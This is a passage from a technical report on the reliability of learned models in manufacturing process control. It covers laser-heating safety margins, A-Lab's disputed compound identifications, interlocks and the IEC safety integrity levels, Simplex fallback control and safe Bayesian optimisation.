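Robotics researchers encountered this problem earlier. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the gap between how well a model fits data and how well it works in a controller. In *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022), the model with the larger open-loop error gave better tracking and had more accurate slopes. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) reports the same result with real drones, where an ordinary neural network predicted recorded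 flights more accurately than a more structured model but gave worse control.

The laser study also contains the opposite case, in which the controller used a poor model but never exceeded the upper temperature limit, so it would have passed a test that counted only overshoots. The network predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction into the next, so its open-loop error grew from 29 K at the first step to 80 K at the fifth. Because the network usually predicted temperatures that were too high, the controller applied too little power on the diagonal. The surface there was below 760 K for 64 per cent of the time and fell as low as 693 K.

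### The cost of the corner data

Corner training made the network less accurate on familiar paths. Its typical open-loop error was 59 per cent higher on the vertical path and 78 per cent higher on the spiral. In closed loop, the surface briefly exceeded 800 K on both paths, which it had not done with the baseline network. On the diagonal, the share of time below 760 K rose from 19 to 36 per cent, with dips of up to 34 K.

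Much of this loss may be avoidable. Halilovic and colleagues kept both sets at 320 simulations to make the comparison fair, so every corner path replaced a familiar one. A manufacturer could instead add the 128 corner simulations to the original 320. At about 41 seconds each, the added simulations would take about an hour and a half.

### A safety margin of 13 kelvin

To remove the remaining overshoots, the team lowered the limit that the controller had to respect:

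T̂ᵢ ≤ 800 − δ

If the network's prediction is too low by no more than δ, the real temperature still stays below 800 K. Predictions that are too high cannot cause an overshoot, so the team counted only errors in the dangerous direction. For each of 25,280 validation samples, they calculated

max(0, true temperature − predicted temperature)

for the first predicted step. The 95th percentile was 13.2 K, which they rounded down to 13. A margin based on errors in both directions would have been 18.5 K, almost half the band.

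With the limit at 787 K, the corner-trained network produced no violations on any of the three paths. The highest temperatures were 796.3 K on the vertical path, 799.5 K on the spiral and 791.8 K on the diagonal. The margin changed mean power by at most 0.06 watts and had little effect on the time spent below 760 K.

Three runs without a violation are encouraging, but the spiral run came within half a kelvin of failing. The margin is designed to cover only 95 per cent of errors, so if errors in use resembled those in the validation data, about 15 of the 310 scored steps in each run would have a larger error. Such an error breaks the limit only when the predicted temperature is close to the ceiling. The lack of violations is therefore probably partly due to the controller's bias towards low power, and a controller designed to target the middle or top of the band would need a new test.

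The validation samples are another weakness. Halilovic and colleagues cut each simulation into overlapping windows and shuffled them before setting aside 20 per cent for validation, so most validation windows had near-copies in the training data. They considered this kind of split inadequate for measuring accuracy and used separate simulations for that, but still calculated the margin from the validation windows. The errors were also measured in simulations with random power, so the gap between test and use described earlier applies here too.

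The margin would probably not have helped the baseline network. If its plan at the corner was 760 K, lowering the ceiling from 800 to 787 K would have changed nothing at that step, because the plan was already below both limits. Halilovic and colleagues acknowledge that the margin does not cover larger errors on unfamiliar shapes and has no formal guarantee.

Other researchers are working on margins that change with the situation. *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins* (2025) uses a network that predicts quantiles instead of a single value, and it also uses a simulation in place of the machine. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) extends conformal prediction to states outside the training data. Its bound on lost coverage depends on how densely the calibration points cover nearby states and inputs, and it assumes that errors change gradually from one state to the next. That assumption looks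 doubtful at a sharp corner, because the baseline network's error was small on the straight segments and jumped to 91 K at the turn.

Adding a margin also changes how the controller behaves, and therefore which states it encounters. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) analyses this problem in systems where other agents react to the controller's new behaviour, with the aim of finding a margin that remains valid for the data it produces. Steel does not react in that way, but the margin still changes the power signal. On the diagonal path, it increased the average change in power between steps from 0.58 to 0.79 watts. Engineers could recalculate the margin from closed-loop runs that already include it, and check that it remains valid.

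### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated plate gave perfect temperature readings. Halilovic and colleagues tested camera noise only in open loop, where 10 K of noise raised the typical error on familiar paths from 6.1 to 9.0 K.

Nothing melts in the simulation, either. *Reinforcement Learning on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Masinelli, Rajani and colleagues, 2025) gives the melting point of a similar stainless steel as 1,400 °C, which is nearly 900 degrees above the top of the temperature band. The model covers only heat flow through solid metal. A 3D printer also has loose powder, flowing liquid metal and vapour, and may reheat the same region in the next layer.

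The controller is also far too slow for a real machine. One prediction takes as long as 3.4 control steps, and each plan needs many predictions. On an ordinary processor, a plan takes 41 milliseconds on average, which is about 330 control steps and slightly longer than the entire 40-millisecond scan. The tests paused the simulation while the controller computed each plan.

Halilovic and colleagues describe the controller as a tool for design and validation. They suggest applying several steps of each plan before solving again, or training another network to choose the power directly. Masinelli and colleagues showed on real equipment that a network can be fast enough. Their small network, running on a programmable chip, calculated the power for a welding laser in 3.54 microseconds. Replacing the optimisation with such a network would also remove the explicit temperature limit that the optimisation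 enforces at each step.

### Tests on real metal printers

In wire-arc printing, a robot melts wire with an electric arc and builds a wall from welded beads. The process is slow enough for predictive control with a neural network. Lu and Wen used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict the bead's height and width (*Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control*, 2026). Their controller adjusted the robot's speed and the wire feed ten times a second. The table shows how much the stainless steel walls varied.

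| Control method | Standard deviation of height (mm) | Standard deviation of width (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant settings | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Fixed formula for height and width | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent network | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Recurrent network, updated after each layer | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The network made the bead height more even but the width slightly less even. For most of each layer, the predicted bead followed the target closely, while the real bead deviated from it, especially near the end of the layer. In open-loop tests, the network had also made its largest height errors at the starts and ends of beads. This result supports part of the laser study's lesson by showing that a controller can meet the target in its model's predictions while the real bead misses it. It does not test the rest of the lesson, because Lu and Wen did not compare two networks with similar open-loop errors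 in closed loop.

Feedback can also make up for a crude model. Park, Chen and Mishra (2024), in *Real-Time Melt Pool Homogenization Through Geometry-Informed Control*, trained a controller in simulation for a printer that melts thin layers of metal powder with a laser. The controller is a simple table that sets the laser power, between 200 and 280 watts, for each of eight situations. It reduced the error in the size of the molten spot by 37 per cent in simulation and by 30 per cent on a real machine printing a new shape. The simulation had not properly captured overheating in narrow channels, but the controller responded to the larger molten spot by reducing the power. A conventional controller did about as well, reducing the error by 32 per cent.

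Some studies that sound like tests on machines are simulations. *In situ monitoring and control of laser-directed energy deposition with wire* (Rahmani Dehaghani, Oldknow and colleagues, 2026) reports the first closed-loop control of both shape and hardness in a process that melts wire with a laser, but the controller ran in software against a neural network trained on data from one printed ring. Chen and colleagues also used a simulator in place of the machine. They halved its melt-pool temperatures because it omits the flow of liquid metal and gives temperatures that are too high. Neither test can reveal an effect that its simulator omits.

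*Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization* (Lin, Zuliani and colleagues, 2026) describes printing steel wedges with a powder-bed laser, using a model calibrated on one printed layer to tune a simple feedback controller. The controller adjusted the laser power 50,000 times a second to try to keep a sensor that measures light from the molten metal at a steady 80 millivolts.

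With constant power, the reading was off by 15.57 millivolts on average. The new controller reduced this to 6.47, slightly better than the 6.70 of an earlier controller tuned with Bayesian optimisation. Both controllers removed the severe overheating and reproduced the tip of the wedge more accurately. But the part printed at constant power had a porosity of 0.33 per cent, compared with 5.52 per cent for the earlier controller. With a heavier penalty for leaving the recommended power range, the new controller reduced porosity to 2.84 per cent, still more than eight times the figure for constant power.

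Lin and colleagues think that the controller sometimes reduced the power too far and left powder unmelted. The constant power of 150 watts was within the recommended range of 140 to 210 watts. Based on the porosity results, they recommend keeping the controller's power within this range where possible. But they also report that restricting the power to a narrow range caused excessive lack of fusion in an earlier trial, so the right limits may depend on the shape of the part.

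Pores can weaken a printed part, and manufacturers use this process for aircraft components and medical devices, so checking for porosity is relevant to safety. The light sensor did not reveal the pores, which the team found only when they cut the wedges open, polished them and examined them under a microscope.

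## Failures and disputed results on the public record

Most known failures of learned models in this industry were reported voluntarily in published studies. BOLD-C cracked dies on a real laser machine, Merck's model made its large errors on real production records but controlled nothing, and the 91 K error occurred in a simulation. Outsiders know much less about failures in working factories. There is no well-known public case of a learned model contributing to an injury, equipment damage or a large loss of product at a chip or materials plant. Regulators' files or company filings may contain smaller cases that never reached the news.

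### Why production failures stay private

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that models rarely fail in production. A fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, affects its costs and bargaining position with customers, so companies treat it as a trade secret. News about yield tends to be second-hand, as in Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026). Employers in many countries must report deaths and serious injuries, but a company generally has no duty to publish the cause of a scrapped lot. Even if the loss is large enough to matter to investors, the company can disclose the amount without mentioning any model involved.

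The company itself may not know the cause. A wafer can go through 2,000 steps, and an investigator who suspects a model needs to know which version was running, what data it received and what it predicted. If the plant retrains the model every week or two and keeps no old versions, the version that was running at the time no longer exists.

Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* that, two days after the fatal October 2026 explosion at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, the company had not said whether production was affected. A preliminary inquiry found that the neck of a pressurised tank holding 8 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride had come off, as Levi (2026) reported in *אירוע "חריג ונדיר"*. In *3 הרוגים בשנתיים ואי־דיווח בזמן אמת*, published in the business newspaper Globes, Gilad (2026) counted three deaths at the site in two years and described public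 criticism of Intel for keeping the inquiry opaque.

At the end of the month, Intel's finance chief told investors that the plant had been shut for about two weeks. The company expected to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters (Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*). The reported cause is mechanical, but coverage of this kind might never mention software that played a part in another accident.

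### How A-Lab identified its products

The best-documented dispute about automated checking concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. The list came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and included only compounds labelled "theoretical" there.

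A-Lab checked its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In a mixture, the patterns of all the components overlap.

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* explains how the software read these patterns. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. Each compound had 200 patterns, which included imperfections such as strain and impurity peaks. To identify a sample, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and chose the most common answer. The confidence score was the share of versions that gave that answer.

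A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce, and adjusts details such as the atomic spacing and the amount of each component until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success; otherwise it tried another recipe. It tested 353 recipes, and about 30 per cent produced their target.

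Neither stage can reliably detect that the true product is missing from the compounds the network was trained on. When it is missing, all 100 versions of the network may return the same wrong compound, the closest match. A good fit in the second stage does not prove the identification is correct, because two different crystals can have almost the same pattern.

### The objections

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis online soon after publication, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full review. The review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

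Their main objection concerns compositional disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, where each element has its own positions. Many of A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. To claim a new material, the team therefore had to show that the atoms were ordered.

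Leeman and colleagues examined 36 products in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample, and found at least one problem with 35 of them.

| Problem | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
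| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

One example is Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce a peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. Leeman and colleagues think the sample was an ordinary random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, and the size of the crystal's repeating unit supports them. It is 4.214 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. If the size changes in proportion to the composition, then

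nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

In Mg₃NiO₄, one metal atom in four is nickel, so a random mixture with the intended ingredients would have almost exactly this size. People had also reground and reheated A-Lab's original product to make this sample. The structure Szymanski and colleagues used for their fit had disordered atoms, so it no longer matched the prediction.

In other cases, X-rays cannot settle whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of one lead compound have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues prefer the disordered form because chemists have known it since the 1980s. For this compound, their objection shows that the claim of a new material is unproven, but not that it is false.

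Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the data from published graphs because they did not have the original measurements. They say their own fits are not definitive.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented more data to argue that A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat describes the new data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. That evidence does not answer the objection about disorder, because ordered and random Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same ingredients in the same proportions.

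The correction came in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and upheld 36 of the 40, or 63 per cent of the targets. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could explain the same peaks. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 products in the table, which include two made with human help and leave out seven in which the target was a minor component.)

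The correction settles part of the dispute. Szymanski and colleagues no longer claim to have discovered dozens of materials, and they acknowledge that earlier experiments had reported the same or closely related compositions for many targets. They also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, even though it can be a known compound by Leeman's definition.

The two groups still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits they examined too poor to support any conclusion. The manual reanalysis, which reviewers checked after publication, found that the fit for each of the 36 upheld compounds was satisfactory only when the target was included. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the corrected record supports automated synthesis guided by X-ray diffraction, but that novelty is limited to what the correction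 allows.

That is a fair reading of A-Lab as a machine for making compounds. Its automated check did less well, since four of its 40 identifications did not qualify even under the looser definition of success. A model that inspects films in a factory could fail in the same way if the fault that occurred is not among the results it can report.

### A stricter test of predicted compounds

Researchers who check their results by hand also find disordered structures and compounds that had already been reported. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together with an electric arc. They compared ordered and disordered models with the X-ray patterns, and counted a compound as a success only if it formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported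 before.

Only three compounds clearly met this standard. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 11 separated into mixtures of other substances. Some of the compounds that failed might form as predicted if made by a method other than arc melting.

The team later searched the literature more thoroughly and found that three of the other products were already known. One was in the main catalogue of experimental crystal structures, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical", the label A-Lab used to choose its targets.

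A simple filter would have caught many of the disordered cases. A model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone gave nine of the ten disordered products a probability above 50 per cent, and gave the three new compounds 18 to 20 per cent. The filter would not have helped with the mixtures, because nine of those 11 also scored 20 per cent or below.

### A productivity study that MIT disavowed

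In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a much-cited paper on the benefits of AI in materials research. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that research teams with an AI tool at a large US company produced 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations. Unlike in the A-Lab dispute, critics had no published measurements to examine.

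On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a paper on AI's effect on science. The university had asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and its author had left MIT. MIT did not say what was wrong with the data because its review was confidential. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. No journal had published the paper, but it was already influencing discussions and forecasts about AI and science.

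After MIT's statement, these figures can no longer be used as evidence that AI tools help materials researchers, though the statement does not show that the tools fail to help. The precise numbers came from inside one company, and readers had no way to test them. AMEC's reported gains in uniformity and rework have the same weakness, although there is no sign that they are false.

### A comparison from before machine learning

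On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The accident illustrates what can happen when people trust an instrument outside its range, although no learned model was involved. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the events in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower whose level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span within the bottom 2.7 metres. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent, by which time the liquid was already above the measured span. The next shift pumped in more liquid with the outlet valve closed, but the reading slowly fell. The CSB later calculated the actual levels.

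| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading (m) | Actual level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night filling | 99% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 | 43 |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 | 48 |

At 13:14 the liquid overflowed at the top, and about six minutes later the escaped vapour exploded.

The reading never reached 100 per cent, so the operator believed the level was still within the transmitter's range. He also expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A learned model used outside its validated range can mislead people in the same way. The cases differ in that operators had reported the transmitter as inaccurate before the restart, and supervisors had put off the repair.

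The backups did not correct the mistake. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The transmitter's own alarm did sound at 3:09 and stayed on until the explosion, but operators routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it.

Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have cast doubt on the reading. At 10:10 the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and only 4,100 leaving through the level control valve. The CSB thinks the actual outflow was probably zero.

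The transmitter was only one cause among many. The CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

The accident also led to better reporting. Refineries had mostly tracked injuries such as slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The CSB called for indicators of process safety, and in 2010 the industry published a standard that groups them into four tiers. The top two tiers are suitable for nationwide public reporting, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Chip makers could adopt a similar scheme for learned models. For example, they could report near misses without disclosing yields by publishing how often an interlock blocked a model's command.

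## Hard limits, interlocks and safe exploration

A plant that lets a learned model choose settings needs protections that still work when the model is wrong. Having protections does not guarantee safety; backup alarms did not prevent the Texas City refinery explosion. The value of these protections depends on how often the model's settings trigger them and what equipment they share with the model.

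### Hazards and layers of protection

An optimiser that sets gas flows, power and temperature can directly affect many of the hazards of a fabrication tool. Silane is a fire hazard. Arsine, used for arsenic doping, destroys red blood cells and is dangerous at a few parts per million. Hydrogen fluoride burns deep into tissue and disturbs the body's calcium balance. Power supplies carry lethal voltages, stray laser light can blind, and some furnaces run at about 1,000 °C.

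The first layer of protection is a check on the recipe before it runs, such as the check against known machine limits in the laser-dicing search by Leeftink and colleagues. This check needs to cover combinations of settings as well as single ones, because a silane flow and an oxygen flow may each be acceptable but form an explosive mixture together. Next, the basic controller holds flows, pressure and temperature at the chosen values. If one strays, an alarm alerts an operator, who may have time to act.

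An interlock acts without waiting for the operator. It might close a gas valve when the exhaust fan stops, or cut the heater's power above a fixed temperature. Gas detection is the last safeguard, because a detector responds only once gas has escaped. It can then limit the harm by shutting off the supply and starting an evacuation.

### What the safety standards require

SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment and materials suppliers, has published S2, a safety guideline for fabrication equipment, since 1991. Baldwin (2019) points out in a presentation that S2 contains "shoulds" but no "musts", and that nobody certifies equipment to it. Chip makers nevertheless refuse to buy equipment without an S2 report from a recognised outside evaluator.

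According to *Semiconductor Equipment Standards*, a set of unofficial engineering notes, S2 requires interlocks to be independent of the process controller wherever a single failure could injure someone. A companion page, *SEMI S2 / S8 / S14*, adds that interlocks must fail to a safe state and that a person must reset them before the machine restarts.

SEMI's experts have found the interlock guidance in S2 inadequate, and a task force began revising it in July 2021. *Critical Revision to Safety Interlock Design Systems in SEMI S2* (Nguyen) lists a concern that an interlock could comply with S2 and still fail to meet safety requirements, although there were no public reports of equipment proven unsafe. The task force also replaced "single point failure" with "accumulation of faults", which better describes an interlock that fails undetected months before it is needed. *Major Revisions Underway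 for SEMI S2, S8, and S10 Safety Guidelines* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the work had grown into a major revision of the whole guideline.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards quantify the reliability of safety systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or switch that acts.

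| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers may credit an ordinary controller that does not meet the standard with a risk reduction factor of less than 10. Even that may be too generous, because the controller can itself start the accident. An optimiser that sends set points to the controller should get no more credit than the controller does.

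The 2003 edition also requires the safety system to be separate from such a controller. The two may exchange information if this cannot compromise safety. Any hardware or software that could impair a safety function counts as part of the safety system and must meet the same SIL. An optimiser that could change an interlock's trip point would therefore need a SIL too, which is a good reason to deny it access. IEC (2026) published a collected edition of the series in June, so plants should check the current wording.

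The next edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI explicitly. The draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into technology classes. It covers class I, but class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

### A furnace with and without an interlock

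Suppose a furnace controller would drive the temperature past a dangerous limit once every ten years. Safety engineers call each such event a demand on the interlock. Without an interlock, every demand is an accident, so each furnace would have 0.1 accidents a year, and a fab with 200 of these furnaces would have 20.

Now add an interlock with its own temperature sensor and a relay that cuts the heater's power. Suppose it fails dangerously once a century on average, and technicians test it every year. A failure then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the interlock is out of action 0.5 per cent of the time:

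accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

This is one accident every 2,000 years per furnace, or one every ten years across the fab. The probability of 0.005 falls in the SIL 2 band, and testing twice a year would halve that probability.

### When the interlock shares a sensor

The calculation assumes that whatever causes the demand does not also disable the interlock. A shared temperature sensor breaks this assumption. If the sensor starts to read 50 degrees too low, the controller heats the furnace until the reading looks right, and the interlock sees the same normal reading. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a share c of all demands comes from the shared sensor, and p is the interlock's probability of failure for other reasons, then

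accident rate = demand rate × [c + (1 − c) × p]

| Share of demands caused by the shared sensor | Average time between accidents, per furnace | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 years | 200 |
| 1% | 670 years | 67 |
| 10% | 96 years | 9.6 |

When c is 10 per cent, most of the benefit is lost, and a better relay would hardly help, because even a perfect interlock cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/c. The 2003 text of IEC 61511 therefore forbids sharing a device if its failure would both disrupt control and create a demand, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

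Software can also be a common cause of failure. In experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, the main concern has been faults shared by every identical copy of a program, according to *GURU* (2026), and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A second copy of the optimiser's model is therefore a poor check on the first, much worse than a pressure switch that works by a different principle from the controller's gauge.

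### When the optimiser runs close to the limit

An optimiser can also weaken the protection without changing the interlock. If hotter runs give better product, it will move the process towards the temperature limit, so the interlock will be needed more often.

Suppose the furnace makes 1,000 runs a year, and the peak temperature varies from run to run in a bell curve. If the average peak is 3.7 standard deviations below the limit, the limit is exceeded about 0.11 times a year. With frequent demands, simple multiplication overstates the accident rate, because the first demand after the interlock fails causes an accident and reveals the fault. A better formula is

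accident rate = λ [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

Here λ is the interlock's failure rate (0.01 a year), D is the number of demands a year, and T is the time between tests (one year).

| Distance from average peak to limit (standard deviations) | Demands per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.11 | 1,900 years |
| 3.2 | 0.69 | 360 years |
| 2.7 | 3.5 | 140 years |

Moving one standard deviation closer to the limit makes accidents about 14 times as frequent. It also changes the interlock's rating, because IEC 61508 rates a function with more than one demand a year by its dangerous failures per hour. One dangerous failure a century is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the same hardware now reaches only SIL 1. A fab that installs an optimiser should therefore count interlock trips before and after, and recalculate the risk if trips become more frequent.

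### Falling back to a simpler controller

An interlock usually stops the process, which may scrap the wafers inside. The Simplex architecture can act earlier and more gently. Its monitor switches control from an unverified, high-performance controller to a simpler, verified one when necessary. Engineers originally developed this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The switching rule must be designed for each application.

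The monitor has to switch from the learned controller to the simple one while the simple one can still keep the process within its limit. Suppose a chamber must stay below 900 °C and can heat by at most 2 °C per second. The monitor checks the temperature once a second, the simple controller takes up to 10 seconds to stop the rise, and the sensor may be wrong by 3 °C. The temperature could rise by 2 × (1 + 10) = 22 °C after the last safe check, so the monitor must switch at 900 − 22 − 3 = 875 °C. If the simple controller took at most 5 seconds, the learned one could run up to 885 °C.

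Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in general terms in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The learned controller has more freedom when engineers can certify a larger region from which the fallback can recover the system. Their method for mobile robots prepares several fallback controllers and calculates the safe region for the current conditions. The method kept the system safe when they injected faults.

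The fallback also needs a defined safe state, and switching everything off is not always safe. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous when they occur together, such as several vessels releasing gas into one flare system. In a fab, several tools venting at once could overload a shared exhaust scrubber.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring when a learned system cannot be fully verified. But a monitor can check only what its sensors measure and its rules cover. It can compare a temperature with a limit, or reject inputs far from the training data, as the distance checks in virtual metrology do. It needs a second source of information to detect a plausible but false reading. Its error margin, such as the laser controller's 13 kelvin, covers only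 errors no larger than engineers expected.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation is meant to avoid proposing bad actions, whereas the methods so far stop them after an optimiser has proposed them. Every trial in a safe search has to stay within the limit, while the laser-dicing search could break learned limits along the way.

The best-known method, SafeOpt, starts from at least one setting known to be safe. It requires some measured quantity f to stay at or above a threshold h. After each trial, SafeOpt calculates a lower confidence bound for every setting x from the Gaussian process's prediction μ(x) and uncertainty σ(x):

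ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

It then extends the safe set from S to

S_new = all settings x′ for which some x in S satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between two settings, and L is the steepest rate at which f can change. Suppose f is the number of degrees between the chamber temperature and its limit, so h is 0. If the lower bound at 100 watts is 12 degrees, and the temperature can change by at most 3 degrees per watt, every setting from 96 to 104 watts is safe. SafeOpt next tests whichever safe setting has the greatest uncertainty among those that might be the best or might allow the safe set to grow.

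The guarantee says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the whole search never tries an unsafe setting. It holds only if the starting settings really are safe, L is not too small, the measurement noise has a known limit on its spread, and β is large enough. One valid choice is

β = B + (R/σₙ) √(2 ln[det(I + K/σₙ²) / δ])

R describes the spread of the noise, σₙ² is the noise variance assumed by the Gaussian process, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings. The difficult quantity is B, an upper bound on the norm of f, which is roughly larger for functions that vary more than the kernel implies. The guarantee also assumes that f does not change during the search, which is doubtful in a chamber that drifts.

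### Why the guarantee fails in practice

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually setting β to 2, 3 or 4. This substitution removes the safety guarantee. They also know of no way to calculate B from what an engineer normally knows.

To test whether this matters, they created 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the search 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. "Never started" means the search could not begin exploring from its safe starting point.

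| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The rule of thumb was safe on most functions but failed in more than a quarter of runs on one, and an engineer with a new process cannot know which case applies. Setting B very high for safety is also impractical, because more than two thirds of those searches never started.

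The proposed repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set only if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where y is the latest measurement, taken at x, and E is the largest possible measurement error. If the measured distance from the temperature limit is 15 degrees and the error is at most 3, the search may again move 4 watts. The Gaussian process still chooses the most useful trial within the safe set, but a badly fitted one now costs only time.

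LoSBO's guarantee has no failure probability, but it depends on L and E being correct. If the temperature can actually change by 4 degrees per watt, a 4-watt step could change it by 16 degrees when the margin is only 12. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

Fiedler and colleagues reply that engineers can at least interpret a slope limit and derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. That is a real advantage, but a limit derived from simulation again depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine. In their tests, they calculated L from the artificial functions and added 10 per cent. The zero in the table therefore confirms that the method works with a correct L, but it does not show that a fab could find one.

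*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still follow the rule of thumb of setting β to a constant such as 2 or 3. It also cites a study in which a badly chosen kernel led to safety violations.

### Trials on real equipment

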